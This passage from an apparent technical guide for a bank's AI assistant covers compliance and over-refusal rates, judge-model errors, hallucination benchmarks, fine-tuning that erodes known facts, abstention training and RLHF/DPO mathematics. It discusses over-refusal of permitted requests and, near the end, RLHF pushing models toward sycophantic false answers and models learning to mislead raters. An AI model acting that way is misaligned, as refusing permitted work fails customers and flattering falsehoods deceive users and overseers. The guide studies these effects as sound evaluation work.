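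Compliance needs two more rates. The violation rate is the share of tested answers that break a rule. The over-refusal rate is the share of allowed requests that the assistant declines. A combined score can hide large differences between them, as it does for these two assistants, each tested on 500 allowed requests and 500 forbidden ones:

| | Assistant A | Assistant B |
|---|---:|---:|
| Answers that break a rule | 40 | 10 |
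| Allowed requests refused | 20 | 50 |
| Correctly handled | 940 | 940 |
| Violation rate | 4% | 1% |
| Over-refusal rate | 4% | 10% |

Both assistants handle 94% of requests correctly. The bank would probably prefer B for investment questions, where a violation could bring in the regulator, and A for questions about opening hours and lost cards.

Some compliance scores improve when a model refuses. Rhodes and Singer leave refused requests out of their main score, so a model that refused exactly the requests it would have mishandled would get a perfect score. When they counted every refusal as a violation, the scores of the three models they compared fell by only 1.3 to 2.9 points, but a model that refuses more often could lose far more. They also test each rule with a direct request, a realistic scenario, a borderline case and an attempt to pressure the model. GPT-4o's score was 21 points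 lower under pressure than on direct requests, while the scores of two Claude models held steady. An average over all four kinds would have made that difference harder to see.

The violation rate also depends on who asks the questions. Test writers try to tempt the model into breaking the rules, while customers mostly ask about fees, so the rate on the bank's hardest tests is a poor basis for estimating how many violations happen in a day. The bank should therefore keep a random sample of ordinary questions separate from the difficult ones, with customers' details removed.

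### Judge models and their errors

A judge model usually marks most of the test answers, because staff would otherwise have to read thousands of them each time the prompt changes. The judge can miss violations or raise false alarms, and the bank can measure how often it does each by having staff mark a sample of the same answers.

Liu and colleagues did this with 200 answers. People had labelled 115 of them as wrong, either because they broke a rule or because they withheld something the rules allowed or required. The judge, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, caught 80 of the 115 when it received the handling contract for each request, but only 30 when it received the company's full list of rules instead and had to work out which ones applied. False alarms were rare in both cases. With the contract, the judge wrongly flagged four of the 85 good answers. Writing down the expected answer in advance is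 tedious, but on this evidence it makes the judge more than twice as likely to detect an error.

Once the bank knows a judge's error rates, it can correct the figure the judge reports. Suppose the judge catches 90% of violations and clears 95% of compliant answers, and it reports a violation rate of 8%. If the true rate is *t*, the reported rate consists of the violations it caught plus the false alarms:

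0.08 = 0.90*t* + 0.05(1 − *t*)

Solving this gives *t* = 0.03/0.85, or about 3.5%, which is about 35 violations in 1,000 answers. The judge would catch 32 of them and wrongly flag 48 compliant answers, so most of its flags would be false. This happens with any fairly accurate judge when violations are rare, because there are many more compliant answers to get wrong.

The correction depends on accurate estimates of the judge's error rates. Liu and colleagues' judge raised four false alarms in 85 answers, so its actual false-alarm rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 12%. If that judge reported violations in 8% of answers, the true violation rate could be anywhere from zero to 10%. The bank can narrow this range by having staff mark several hundred additional compliant answers. Staff can also read every answer the judge flags, which would take perhaps an afternoon for 80 answers,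 and a random sample of those it clears.

Changing the judge can change the score even if the assistant stays the same. Rhodes and Singer stored their models' answers and marked them with judges from three companies. One model's overall score varied by as much as 22 points between judges. GPT-4o broke the hard rules in OpenAI's own specification in 35%, 22.5% or 42.5% of cases, depending on the judge. Only two nearly equal models changed places in the ranking. The bank can therefore trust a judge's ranking of two assistants more than the rates it gives them. It should use the same version of the same judge before and after any change. If the vendor retires that version, the bank can re-mark the old answers with the new judge, provided it kept them.

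### How many tests are enough

Suppose the bank runs 300 tests and finds no violations. If the true violation rate were 1%, the chance of 300 clean answers would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. The result therefore makes rates above 1% unlikely, but it can't rule out a rate just below that. The bank has 100,000 conversations every ten days, so a 1% rate would mean about 1,000 conversations with violations in that time.

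If *n* tests produce no violations, the upper limit on the true violation rate, at 95% confidence, is about 3/*n*. Getting the limit down to 0.1% takes about 3,000 tests with no violations. The calculation assumes that the test questions are a random sample of what customers ask and that the judge catches every violation. If the judge misses one violation in ten, the limit from 300 clean tests rises from about 1% to about 1.1%.

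The limits for individual rules are much looser. If the bank has twenty rules and spreads 300 tests evenly, each rule gets 15, and 15 clean answers are consistent with a violation rate of up to 18%. The bank would do better to give investment advice and fraud several hundred tests each and accept a rough estimate for the rule about competitors.

Measuring an improvement takes still more tests. If the violation rate is 3.5% and the bank hopes to halve it with a new prompt or a round of training, the bank needs about 1,300 tests before the change and another 1,300 after it to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. With 200 tests each time, it would expect seven violations before and three or four after, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

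The bank should also put each question to the assistant more than once, because a model can answer the same question differently each time. Malik and colleagues ran their contract decisions ten times at the setting meant to remove randomness. With the original guidelines, GPT-4.1 was right 76.1% of the time on a single run, but on all ten runs for only 69.1% of decisions. The figures for the full PolicyGuard system were 93.4% and 92.1%. Repeated runs show how consistent an answer is, but ten runs of one question don't count as ten questions in the sample-size calculation.

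### Public hallucination tests in late 2026

Public tests for the two kinds of hallucination can help the bank choose which models to try. Some test what a model says from memory, and others test whether it sticks to a document.

The main current test of memory is AA-Omniscience, from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares models. The original version, described in *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), had 6,000 questions on subjects such as law, health, business and software. The models answer without documents or search tools, under instructions that it is better to abstain than to be wrong. Another model marks each answer as correct, partly correct, incorrect or not attempted. For example, when a question asks for the energy content of coal coke to one decimal place, 24.8 is correct, 25 is partly correct and 28.0 is incorrect.

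The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. When the test came out in November 2025, only three of 36 models scored above zero, and Claude 4.1 Opus led with 4.8. A model that declined every question would have scored zero and come fourth. A year later the scores are far higher, even though the current 3,000-question version leaves out questions that had become too easy. Around the start of November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* leaderboard had Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first with 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46.

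Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, at 68%, so subtracting its net score gives wrong answers to about 22% of the questions. For Gemini 4 Carbon, the published net score and hallucination rate imply the following:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained or partly right |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | about 59% | about 5% | about 36% |

The model that gives more correct answers also gives over four times as many wrong ones. On this evidence, the more cautious model looks like the better starting point for the bank's assistant, because the assistant can pass a customer to staff.

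Artificial Analysis also publishes a "hallucination rate", which divides wrong answers by all the answers that weren't fully right, including abstentions. It can therefore be much higher than the share of all questions that a model gets wrong. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported a rate of 72.6% for Fable 5.1, which it tested in September on the earlier version of the questions. Since 67.2% of the model's answers were right, it was wrong on about 24% of questions. The older Claude Fable 5 had a rate of 63.6% and an accuracy of 65.4%, so it was wrong on about 22%. The shares of right and wrong answers were both 1.8 points higher for the newer model, so the net score didn't change.

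A very low hallucination rate can also be misleading. On an earlier leaderboard in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*, a tiny model called MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest rate, 1%, presumably because it declined to answer nearly everything it didn't know, which would be most of the test. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the company now counts accuracy and hallucination separately in its overall ranking of models and gives accuracy twice the weight.

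None of these questions are about the bank's fees, and the bank's assistant normally has documents to work from. The test is most relevant when the search fails to find the right passage, as it does for 1,000 questions a day in the earlier example. A model that readily abstains on AA-Omniscience when it lacks the answer may be more likely to abstain in those cases too, but the bank would have to check that with its own questions.

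When the search does find the right passage, faithfulness to it matters more. Vectara, which sells retrieval software, runs the best-known public test of faithfulness. It gives each model unpublished articles to summarise, then uses its own detection model to score each summary between 0 and 1 for how well the article supports it. Any summary below 0.5 counts as a hallucination. CodingFleet's *AI Model Hallucination Rates 2026* (2026) reproduces results from May 2026 that show hallucination rates of about 10% to 12% for several leading models. Those figures are second-hand and already old for this field, so a buyer should check Vectara's leaderboard for current ones.

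The detector makes mistakes too, as any judge does. In *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025), Vectara's researchers say they built FaithJudge because of the limits of existing detectors. FaithJudge is a judge model that works from examples of hallucinations that people have marked. Its leaderboard covers question answering and descriptions of data as well as summaries. Question answering is much closer to the bank's work. A summary can leave out anything the model is unsure of, but a customer who asks about a fee wants that particular fee.

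Some newer tests check how models use documents as part of a longer job. In Harvey LAB-AA, which Artificial Analysis runs with 120 private tasks from the legal AI company Harvey, models produce legal work from source files. A task scores zero if the result contains any material hallucination, however good the rest is. A compliance department would treat a wrong loan term in much the same way. Artificial Analysis also runs 𝜏³-Banking, in which a model has to search a financial company's large knowledge base and carry out customers' requests. This is the right subject, but the test measures whether the model completes the request, and the bank's assistant isn't allowed to move money. The bank has to write its own questions about details such as the savings account's notice period or the fee for a card payment in Lisbon.

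## Supervised fine-tuning without teaching the model to guess

Suppose the bank has improved its prompts and search, but the assistant's answers are still too long and it is still slow to pass worried customers to staff. Supervised fine-tuning can change both behaviors with a few thousand examples. But a good answer about banking nearly always contains facts, and training makes the model more likely to produce every word of an example, including the fee in an answer that staff wrote to demonstrate tone. Researchers have repeatedly found that a model that learns new facts this way starts getting old ones wrong.

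### How a training run works

Staff first write the examples, each of which pairs a prompt with the answer the assistant should give. The prompt should match real use as closely as possible, so it should include the system prompt and any passages the search would have fetched, as well as the customer's question. Before training, the bank sets aside perhaps 500 of its 5,000 examples for testing.

Training software feeds the rest to the model in small batches. At each position in an answer, the software calculates a loss, which is large when the model gave the correct token a low probability. Xu, Zheng and Song (2026), in *PRISM*, write the standard loss for one example as

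*L* = −(1/*N*) Σ *mₜ* log *p*(*yₜ* | *x*, *y*₁, …, *yₜ*₋₁)

Here *x* is the prompt and *yₜ* is the correct token at position *t*. The mask *mₜ* is 1 if position *t* counts towards the loss and 0 otherwise, and *N* is the number of positions that count.

In a simplified example, the answer "The fee is 2.75%" has five tokens, one of which is "2.75". Before fine-tuning, the model gives "2.75" a probability of 2% and each of the other four tokens 90%. The four easy tokens each add −ln 0.9, or about 0.11, to the loss, while the number adds −ln 0.02, or 3.91, which is 90% of the total loss. Staff may have written the example to show a short, direct answer, but the strongest training signal comes from the one token the model had no way of knowing.

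Masking the prompt matters because prompts are long. With a 3,000-token system prompt and a 100-token answer, 97% of the positions in an unmasked loss would train the model to write the bank's instructions. *R-Tuning* (Zhang, Diao and colleagues, 2023) follows the usual practice of leaving the question out of the loss and training only on the target reply.

After each batch, an algorithm changes the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. A full pass through the examples is an epoch. The bank has to run enough epochs that the model no longer answers much as it did before, but not so many that it memorises the examples and gets worse at other tasks. The usual safeguard is early stopping, in which staff test the model after each epoch and keep the version that scores best. The test should include general questions that the model answered correctly before training, because testing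 only on examples about tone won't show whether it has forgotten something.

The bank also has to choose between full tuning and LoRA, which trains small added matrices. Both use the same examples and loss. Although LoRA makes a smaller change to the model, it gives only a little protection to what the model already knows.

### What happens when the examples contain new facts

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, ran the experiment that most later work builds on. They first had to find out what their model, a mid-sized version of Google's PaLM 2, already knew. They put each question to it with ten different sets of sample questions in the prompt, and each time they recorded its most probable answer and 16 random samples. They then sorted the facts:

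- **Highly known:** the most probable answer was right every time.
- **Maybe known:** the most probable answer was right some of the time.
- **Weakly known:** only a random sample was ever right.
- **Unknown:** the model never gave the right answer.

The team trained the model on equally sized datasets with different shares of facts it didn't already know, then tested it on facts that weren't in the training examples. The model could answer the test questions only from what it had learned in pretraining, so the team treated falling accuracy as a sign of hallucination.

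The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. After five to ten epochs, when test scores usually peaked, it had learned most of the known examples and few of the unknown ones. If training stopped there, removing the unknown examples from the training data made almost no difference to the score. By 50 epochs the model had learned all the examples, and the unknown ones had lowered its test score in proportion to their number. A model trained only on unknown facts fell from 37.5% to 25.8% on the whole test between early stopping and the end of training. On the facts it had known best before fine-tuning, it fell from 95.6% to 55.8%.

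The damage also spread to types of questions that weren't in the training set. For instance, training the model on the locations of unfamiliar places could make it worse at naming company founders. A bank that tests a tuned assistant only on fees could easily miss this.

### Does the model learn to guess, or does it forget?

One explanation is that SFT teaches the model to answer whether or not it has the information, because every example pairs a question with a confident answer. The researcher John Schulman suggested this in a 2023 talk, and Zhang and colleagues argue that training only on correct answers teaches a model to guess. A rival explanation is interference, in which learning new facts damages old ones because the model represents similar things in similar ways. The model may also lack the capacity to store more facts.

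Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, tried to separate these explanations. They use "hallucination" narrowly, for a wrong answer to a question the model answered correctly before training. Their figures therefore measure lost knowledge, not invented answers to questions the model could never answer or departures from a supplied document. Most of the experiments used a version of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards.

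The team trained the model on 8,000 facts it knew well and 8,000 it didn't know, then tested it on held-out facts that it also knew well. In the first epoch or two, the model learned the question-and-answer format, and its accuracy on the held-out facts peaked at 93%. That accuracy fell by about 15 points as the model learned the unknown facts. There was no such drop when the team left those facts out, so they caused it, rather than fine-tuning itself.

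To find out how, they invented places and assigned each one a real country. Some names recombined pieces of real ones, such as Bergadena, from Bergamo and Pasadena. Others were random identifiers such as Loc_fcfb46ee. The model learned both kinds completely. It lost 39 points on real places it used to know after learning a million name-like places, but only about 4 after learning a million random identifiers.

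A habit of answering can't easily explain that gap, since both sets gave the model the same amount of practice. Limited capacity can't either, because a million identifiers should have used up as much of it as a million names. The team also tested partly random names. With 10,000 new places, the loss was 10.3 points for fully name-like names, 7.2 with one piece of the name replaced, 3.8 with two replaced, and 2.1 for random identifiers.

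Kaplan and colleagues explain this with a simplified model of memory, in which each place has a vector *k* and the network links that vector to a country. One training step on "Bergadena is in Greece" changes the score of "Greece" as an answer about Milan by roughly

*η* × *a* × (*k*(Bergadena) · *k*(Milan))

where *η* is the learning rate, which sets the size of each step, and *a* depends only on the answers. The dot product is large if the network represents the two places similarly. Each nudge is small, but after enough of them "Greece" can overtake "Italy". Facts that the model held less firmly should go first, and they did: accuracy on "maybe known" facts fell from about 64% to 43%. The formula predicts which facts are most at risk better than it predicts how many the model will lose.

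A bank's products are probably closer to Bergadena than to a random identifier. Hundreds of savings accounts have names like "Easy Saver", so examples about one bank's account could disturb what the model knows about savings accounts in general. Nobody seems to have tested this on a bank's data.

None of this disproves the guessing habit. Kaplan and colleagues tested only questions that the model used to get right, so they couldn't have seen it guess more often at things it never knew. Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026), in *Stick to What You Know*, ran an experiment that could. They trained three copies of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on the same prompts, with 1,777 answers and 302 refusals in each set. They varied whether the factual claims in the answers were ones that the base model already knew. Then they asked each copy for biographies of 500 people:

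| Share of known claims in training | Biographies declined |
|---:|---:|
| 100% | 214 |
| 50% | 13 |
| 0% | 4 |

All three copies saw the same number of refusals in training, so the difference has to come from the answers. The comparison isn't perfect, since the answers in the 100% set contained more claims on average and the team tested only one model, but the effect is very large. Interference probably explains why a model loses facts it had, and imitation probably explains why it guesses when it should abstain.

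The bank's examples may also be close to the worst case. In *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025) invented people and gave each a birth year, a death year, a university and a subject of study. They first trained a small model on facts about some of these people, the familiar ones. Then they fine-tuned it on questions about all four attributes, but every example of one attribute, such as birth year, was about an unfamiliar person. After three epochs, the model's accuracy on that attribute for familiar people was less than half that of a model fine-tuned only on familiar people. Part of the gap may arise because the comparison model got further training on that attribute for familiar people. But accuracy fell much less when the fine-tuning set kept some examples of that attribute about familiar people.

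Dang and colleagues link this to attention, which is how a model weighs earlier tokens when it computes the next one. After learning new facts, the model gave less weight to the person's name and more to the words around it. Errors therefore spread more to questions with similar wording than to questions with similar meaning. Accuracy fell by 16.6 points on questions that used similar words to ask something different, but by only 6.7 points on questions that asked the same thing in different words. Every fee in the bank's examples will be new to the model, and customers tend to ask about fees in similar words.

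### Protecting what the model already knows

Self-distillation, the most successful remedy that Kaplan and colleagues tried for a model that has to learn new facts, adds a second term to the loss. They trained the model for one epoch on known facts, so that it learned the format, and saved a frozen copy. They then continued on the full set with

*L* = *L*(SFT) + *λD*

where *D* measures how far the model's next-token probabilities have moved from those of the frozen copy, and *λ* sets the strength of the penalty. (They used 1.) Suppose the frozen copy, asked about Bergadena, thinks Italy most likely, then Spain. The model can still learn "Greece", but the penalty discourages it from rearranging the other countries more than it has to. In a test with 10,000 name-like places, applying the penalty to just the 76 most probable tokens cut the loss of old facts from about 10 points to 3, as good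 as applying it to the whole vocabulary. Applying it to 76 random tokens did nothing, and neither did a moderate penalty on changes to the weights themselves.

If the bank doesn't want the model to learn new facts at all, it can freeze part of the network. Language models alternate attention layers, which move information between tokens, with feed-forward layers, which process each token separately and store much of the factual knowledge. These are the results of the main experiment at the end of training:

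| Method | New facts learned | Held-out known facts still right |
|---|---:|---:|
| Standard SFT | 94.6% | 78.0% |
| LoRA (rank 64) | 94.8% | 83.4% |
| Self-distillation | 93.4% | 90.8% |
| Training attention layers only | 1.0% | 93.1% |
| Standard SFT on known facts only | none in the set | 95.8% |

Self-distillation ended only about 2 points below the 93% peak while the model learned nearly all the new facts. Training the attention layers alone taught the model the format and almost none of the new facts, which suits a bank that only wants to change the tone. In larger models, with 7 to 8 billion parameters, training all the attention weights no longer protected the old facts, and the team had to restrict training to a single type of attention matrix. Self-distillation held up better on these models, ending 2 to 3 points below training on known facts alone, compared with 11 to 12 points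 for standard SFT.

To test training data more realistic than neat lists of facts, the team repeated the experiment on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a public set of instructions and answers. They checked the small model on 229 facts it had known well. Standard SFT finished 7.4 points below the highest accuracy any run had reached, self-distillation 1.7 points below, and attention-only training 0.9 points below. These effects are modest. A gap of 7.4 points is 17 of the 229 answers, and standard SFT finished only about six answers below its own starting point. Self-distillation and attention-only training finished with slightly more correct answers than they started with.

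The protection had little effect on helpfulness. A judge model preferred the tuned model's answers to reference answers 50.5% of the time after standard SFT, 52.3% after self-distillation and 47.2% after attention-only training, up from roughly 39% before any tuning. The run also shows that choosing when to stop training by helpfulness alone can select a less accurate model. The standard version scored best on helpfulness after four epochs, but its factual accuracy had peaked at 86.9% after three and had dropped to 80.3% by the fourth.

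Self-distillation requires a second copy of the model in memory during training and somebody who can edit the training code. Customers of a hosted service that accepts only a file of examples and a few settings can't use it, so their choice is mainly what to put in the file.

### One example, handled several ways

Suppose a customer in the training set asks what it costs to pay by card in Lisbon. A member of staff has written the answer: "Portugal uses the euro, and we charge 2.75% on card payments abroad." The model already knows about the euro but has never seen the bank's fee. The remedies treat this example quite differently:

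| Remedy | What the model trains on | Is the fee a target? |
|---|---|---|
| Sort the examples | Nothing, because staff drop the example | No |
| Rewrite the answer | The sentence about the euro, or a refusal | No |
| Add known facts late | The full answer, followed later by familiar facts | Yes |
| Mask the fact | The full answer, with no loss on "2.75" | No |
| Train abstention | "I don't know that fee, so I'll pass you to a colleague" | No |
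| Self-distillation | The full answer, with a penalty for drifting | Yes |
| Freeze most weights | The full answer, with little ability to store it | Yes, but it barely sticks |
| Supply the document | The full answer, with the fee schedule in the prompt | Yes, but the model can copy it |

**Sorting** the examples and removing those with unknown facts prevented most of the damage from long training, without lowering the best score, in tests by Gekhman and colleagues. But their method takes a lot of computation, because the model must generate 170 answers per example, or 850,000 for the bank's 5,000 examples. The bank also shouldn't keep only the facts that the model knows best. Training on "maybe known" facts gave a score of 43.6% on the full test, against 40.5% for "highly known" ones, apparently because the model needs practice with facts it recalls unreliably. The bigger difficulty is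 that almost every example about the bank's own products would count as unknown, so staff would lose most of their work, including the parts that show the model how to answer politely.

**Rewriting** keeps more of the training data. In Becker and colleagues' Recall Rewrite method, a stronger model splits each answer into separate claims and writes five questions about each claim. The base model answers every question twice. A claim counts as known if the answers to at least two questions support it and the answers to no more than two contradict it. The stronger model then removes the unknown claims, or replaces the answer with a refusal if too little is left. On a public set of 3,468 general conversations, 79% of the claims that depended on knowledge counted as known. The share would presumably be lower for a bank's examples.

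In the biography test, rewriting raised the share of claims that the evidence supported from 36% to 56%. Unsupported claims fell from about 9,000 to 2,000, but supported ones also fell by about half, from 5,061 to 2,561, because the model declined 252 of the 500 requests. One widely used score rose from 34 to 76, but it counts a refusal as a perfect answer, so a vendor who quoted only that score would hide both the refusals and the loss of supported claims. In another test, the model also refused 30 of 541 harmless instructions, mostly requests for creative writing.

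UNITcut, which uses fewer resources, drops claims to which the base model assigns low probability. It kept nearly all the supported claims and removed about a third of the unsupported ones. It looks like the better choice if customers need answers more than caution. Another method, FLAME, replaces the human answers with the base model's own. This brought no improvement, since those answers contain the model's mistakes.

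**Adding known facts late** is the easiest change to make. Dang and colleagues trained a model first on only new facts, then on a final batch of familiar ones, which made up 5%, 10% or 20% of the whole set. At 20%, accuracy on the invented people came close to that of a model trained only on known facts. Shuffling the same examples together worked much less well. Attention to the names also recovered, and the method helped even with attributes that the final batch didn't cover. Most of these experiments used small models, though the team checked key findings on models with up to 32 billion parameters. The bank would need about 1,250 familiar facts to follow its 5,000 examples, and a service that keeps them in order, but this year's fee would still be trained into the weights.

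**Masking** sets *mₜ* to zero for "2.75", so the model learns the sentence around the number but not the number. The danger for the bank is that the model is still trained to write "we charge", and with a real customer it then has to supply a figure itself. Xu and colleagues at Tencent found that masking risky facts was not enough. On a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, the average score on three factual tests was 74.0 with ordinary SFT and 73.8 with masking alone. Their full method, which also lowers the probability of a risky word if the word would remain the model's first choice, scored 74.5. The gain was larger on an 8-billion-parameter model, from 73.0 to 75.7. But small changes in the strength of the penalty on risky words moved the smaller model's instruction-following score by 10 points or more, so its half-point gain on the factual tests is weak evidence of an improvement.

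**Training abstention** does the most to reduce guessing. R-Tuning, by Zhang and colleagues, checks the model's answer to every training question. It adds "I am sure" to the end of the training answer if the model was right and "I am unsure" if it was wrong, then trains the model on the result with the ordinary loss. This main version keeps the correct answer in the training data, so the bank's model would still train on the fee. A variant that replaces the answer with an admission of ignorance suits the bank better.

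Gekhman and colleagues tried the replacement on a set in which half the facts were unknown. The published figures convert into the three rates that the bank uses:

| | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Ordinary SFT | 43% | 57% | 0% |
| Unknown facts relabelled "I don't know" | 36% | 22% | 41% |

The model gave 7 percentage points fewer right answers and 35 points fewer wrong ones. That is worthwhile if a wrong answer does more than about a fifth as much harm as a right one does good, which is surely true for a bank. Relabelling also prevented the overfitting. After 50 epochs, the model was still right on 61.8% of the questions it answered.

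R-Tuning's models refused 87% to 99% of questions about invented concepts or with false premises, while ordinary SFT models refused at most 35%. None of these questions deserved an answer, so the tests don't show whether the models would also refuse questions they should answer. On ordinary questions, R-Tuning's confidence scores separated right answers from wrong ones better than ordinary SFT's in 10 of 12 comparisons, often by small margins.

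Abstention training can also fail in use. In *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025), half of a model's training prompts included an instruction to say "I don't know" when a question had no answer. When the researchers removed that instruction from the test prompts, the model's accuracy on unanswerable questions dropped to zero. The bank should keep the instruction in its system prompt after training. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) found that refusal training also prevents only some errors. When a wrong answer drew on what the model associated with the subject, the tuned models refused only 28% to 33% of the time. Giving the wrong fee for a familiar type of card seems very much like that kind of error.

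The order of training may also matter. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) trained models to refuse both harmful requests and questions they couldn't answer. Teaching the safety refusals first substantially reduced general ability and factual correctness, while the reverse order preserved them. A bank that tunes a finished assistant can't choose the order, because the laboratory has already done the safety training, which further tuning can weaken. The bank could instead use reinforcement learning to reward abstention, or handle abstention in the prompt.

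**Supplying the document** in the prompt avoids most of these compromises, and it should be the bank's first choice for any example that states a fee. Becker and colleagues don't count claims already in the prompt as things the model needs to know. With the fee schedule in the prompt, the model might give "2.75" a probability of 95% before any fine-tuning. The loss on that token would then be 0.05 instead of 3.91, so training would do little to make the model memorize the number and could mostly adjust the length and tone of the answer.

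The bank also needs examples in which the search has failed. *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* (2025) describes a version of refusal training for models that work with documents. The model is trained to give the correct answer when it can, from memory or from the passages, and to refuse when it can't. For the Lisbon question, staff would write one example with the right passage and the 2.75% fee, and another with an irrelevant passage and a handover to a colleague. Without the first kind, the model could learn to decline fee questions even when the fee schedule is in its prompt. Staff should also check that the passage supports every claim in the answer. Becker and colleagues cite earlier work in which removing examples that departed from their documents made a retrieval model more faithful. If an employee adds from memory that the bank waives the fee for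 the first month, the example teaches the assistant to add details that aren't in the passage.

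## Training on human preferences and what raters reward

Supervised fine-tuning needs someone to write a good answer to every prompt. Choosing the better of two answers is quicker, and some qualities, such as tact with a bereaved customer, are easier to recognise than to write. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) notes that comparisons are often easier to collect than expert answers, which is much of the appeal of RLHF. But raters can reward only what they notice, so they may prefer a friendly answer about savings even if it is false.

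### From one comparison to a changed model

Suppose a customer of the bank writes, "I can take my savings out whenever I like, can't I?" The model produces two answers: a warm yes (answer A) and the correct information that the account requires thirty days' notice (answer B).

The reward model turns its scores, *r*, into predictions with the Bradley-Terry model, a standard formula for paired comparisons:

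*P*(A preferred to B) = *e*^*r*(A) / (*e*^*r*(A) + *e*^*r*(B)) = *σ*(*r*(A) − *r*(B))

Here *σ*(*z*) = 1/(1 + *e*^−*z*), which converts any number into a probability. If A scores 1.0 and B scores 0.4, the gap is 0.6 and the reward model predicts that a rater will choose A 65% of the time. Training then compares the prediction with the rater's actual choice, using the loss

*L* = −ln *σ*(*r*(preferred) − *r*(rejected))

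If the rater chose A, the loss is −ln 0.65, or 0.44. If the rater chose B, it is −ln 0.35, or 1.04, and training changes the scores more. Over many comparisons, training adjusts the gap until the predictions match the raters' choices. So if 65% of raters choose the friendly wrong answer, a gap of 0.6 in its favour accurately predicts their choices, and more data from the same raters won't remove it.

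The reinforcement learning step then tries to maximise, on average over the model's own answers,

*r*(*x*, *y*) − *β* ln[*π*(*y*|*x*) / *π*ref(*y*|*x*)]

where *π* is the probability that the model now gives answer *y* to prompt *x*, and *π*ref is the probability that it did so before this step. The second term is the penalty for drifting from the starting model. (Its average, without the *β*, is the Kullback-Leibler divergence.) The penalty is there because the reward model is accurate only for answers like the ones raters saw, and a model that drifts too far can find strange text that scores well.

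This objective has an exact solution, which practical algorithms approximate. The ideal model multiplies the starting probability of each answer by *e*^(*r*/*β*) and rescales the results to add up to 1. Training therefore multiplies the odds of A against B by *e*^(0.6/*β*). Suppose the starting model gives answer A 30% of the time and B 70%:

| Strength of the penalty (*β*) | Odds of A multiplied by | Share of customers who get A |
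|---|---:|---:|
| Before training | 1 | 30% |
| 1 | 1.8 | 44% |
| 0.5 | 3.3 | 59% |
| 0.1 | 403 | 99% |

With a weak penalty, the model almost always gives the kind of answer that raters only moderately prefer. The bank would have turned an assistant that was right 70% of the time into one that is almost always wrong, while every measure of rater approval went up.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) drops the reward model. Rafailov and colleagues noticed that the solution also works in reverse: the amount by which training has changed an answer's probability implies the score that would have produced the change. That score is *β* ln(*π*/*π*ref) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Both answers share the prompt, so the extra term cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. Putting the difference into the reward model's loss gives

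*L*(DPO) = −ln *σ*( *β* ln[*π*(preferred)/*π*ref(preferred)] − *β* ln[*π*(rejected)/*π*ref(rejected)] )

This formula uses only the model and a frozen copy of it, so a company can train directly on a file of pairs. At the start the two copies are identical and the loss is ln 2, or 0.69. Suppose a rater chose the correct answer, B, over A, and training has doubled B's probability and halved A's. With *β* at 0.1, the gap between their implied scores is 0.1 × (0.69 + 0.69), or 0.14, and the loss has fallen to 0.63. Training keeps widening the gap, but more weakly as the implied scores move into the right order.

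*A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) credits DPO with making training much simpler and more stable. DPO doesn't correct bad ratings, though, because it aims for the same ideal model as RLHF. If 65% of raters choose A, DPO with *β* at 0.1, like RLHF, aims to multiply A's odds by 403.

### InstructGPT hallucinated more after RLHF than after SFT

InstructGPT, which Ouyang and colleagues trained in 2022, is the standard example of RLHF's success. Raters preferred its answers to those of GPT-3, the base model of the same size, 85% of the time. They also preferred the version of InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to GPT-3 with 175 billion. Ouyang and colleagues report that InstructGPT hallucinated about half as often as GPT-3 (21% against 41%) on "closed-domain" tasks, such as summarising a document. These figures measure statements that the source text doesn't support.

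That comparison leaves out the model in between. OpenAI published all three in January 2022 in its announcement, *Aligning language models to follow instructions*, with results combined across model sizes:

| | GPT-3 | After SFT | After RLHF |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Closed-domain hallucination rate | 41.4% | 7.8% | 17.2% |
| TruthfulQA score (higher is better) | 0.224 | 0.206 | 0.413 |
| Suitable for a customer assistant | 81.1% | 88.0% | 90.2% |

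Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) removed about four-fifths of the hallucinations, but reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) then more than doubled the remaining rate. The two figures for RLHF, 17.2% and the paper's 21%, don't match, but both are more than twice the SFT rate. Raters still scored the RLHF model much higher for quality. They may have preferred fuller answers, which have more room for invented details, but the published rates aren't enough to confirm this.

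By contrast, on TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to elicit common misconceptions, the RLHF model did far better than GPT-3, while the SFT model did slightly worse. Ouyang and colleagues call the improvement small but significant when people marked the answers, and they note that the automatic scores overstated it. RLHF therefore seems to have made the model somewhat better at avoiding popular falsehoods but worse at sticking to a document. The second effect matters more for the bank's assistant, which mostly works from documents.

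These models are far behind today's, so current ones shouldn't be expected to show the same percentages, but the comparison between training stages is still useful. A vendor that sells SFT followed by RLHF should report the hallucination rate after each stage, because the overall result can be good even if RLHF increased hallucinations.

### What raters miss and what they like

Checking every claim in an answer takes longer than reading it, so people under time pressure fall back on shortcuts. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) cite earlier studies in which people approved flawed answers because the answers were assertive, long or sycophantic. A sycophantic answer agrees with the user at the expense of the truth, as answer A does.

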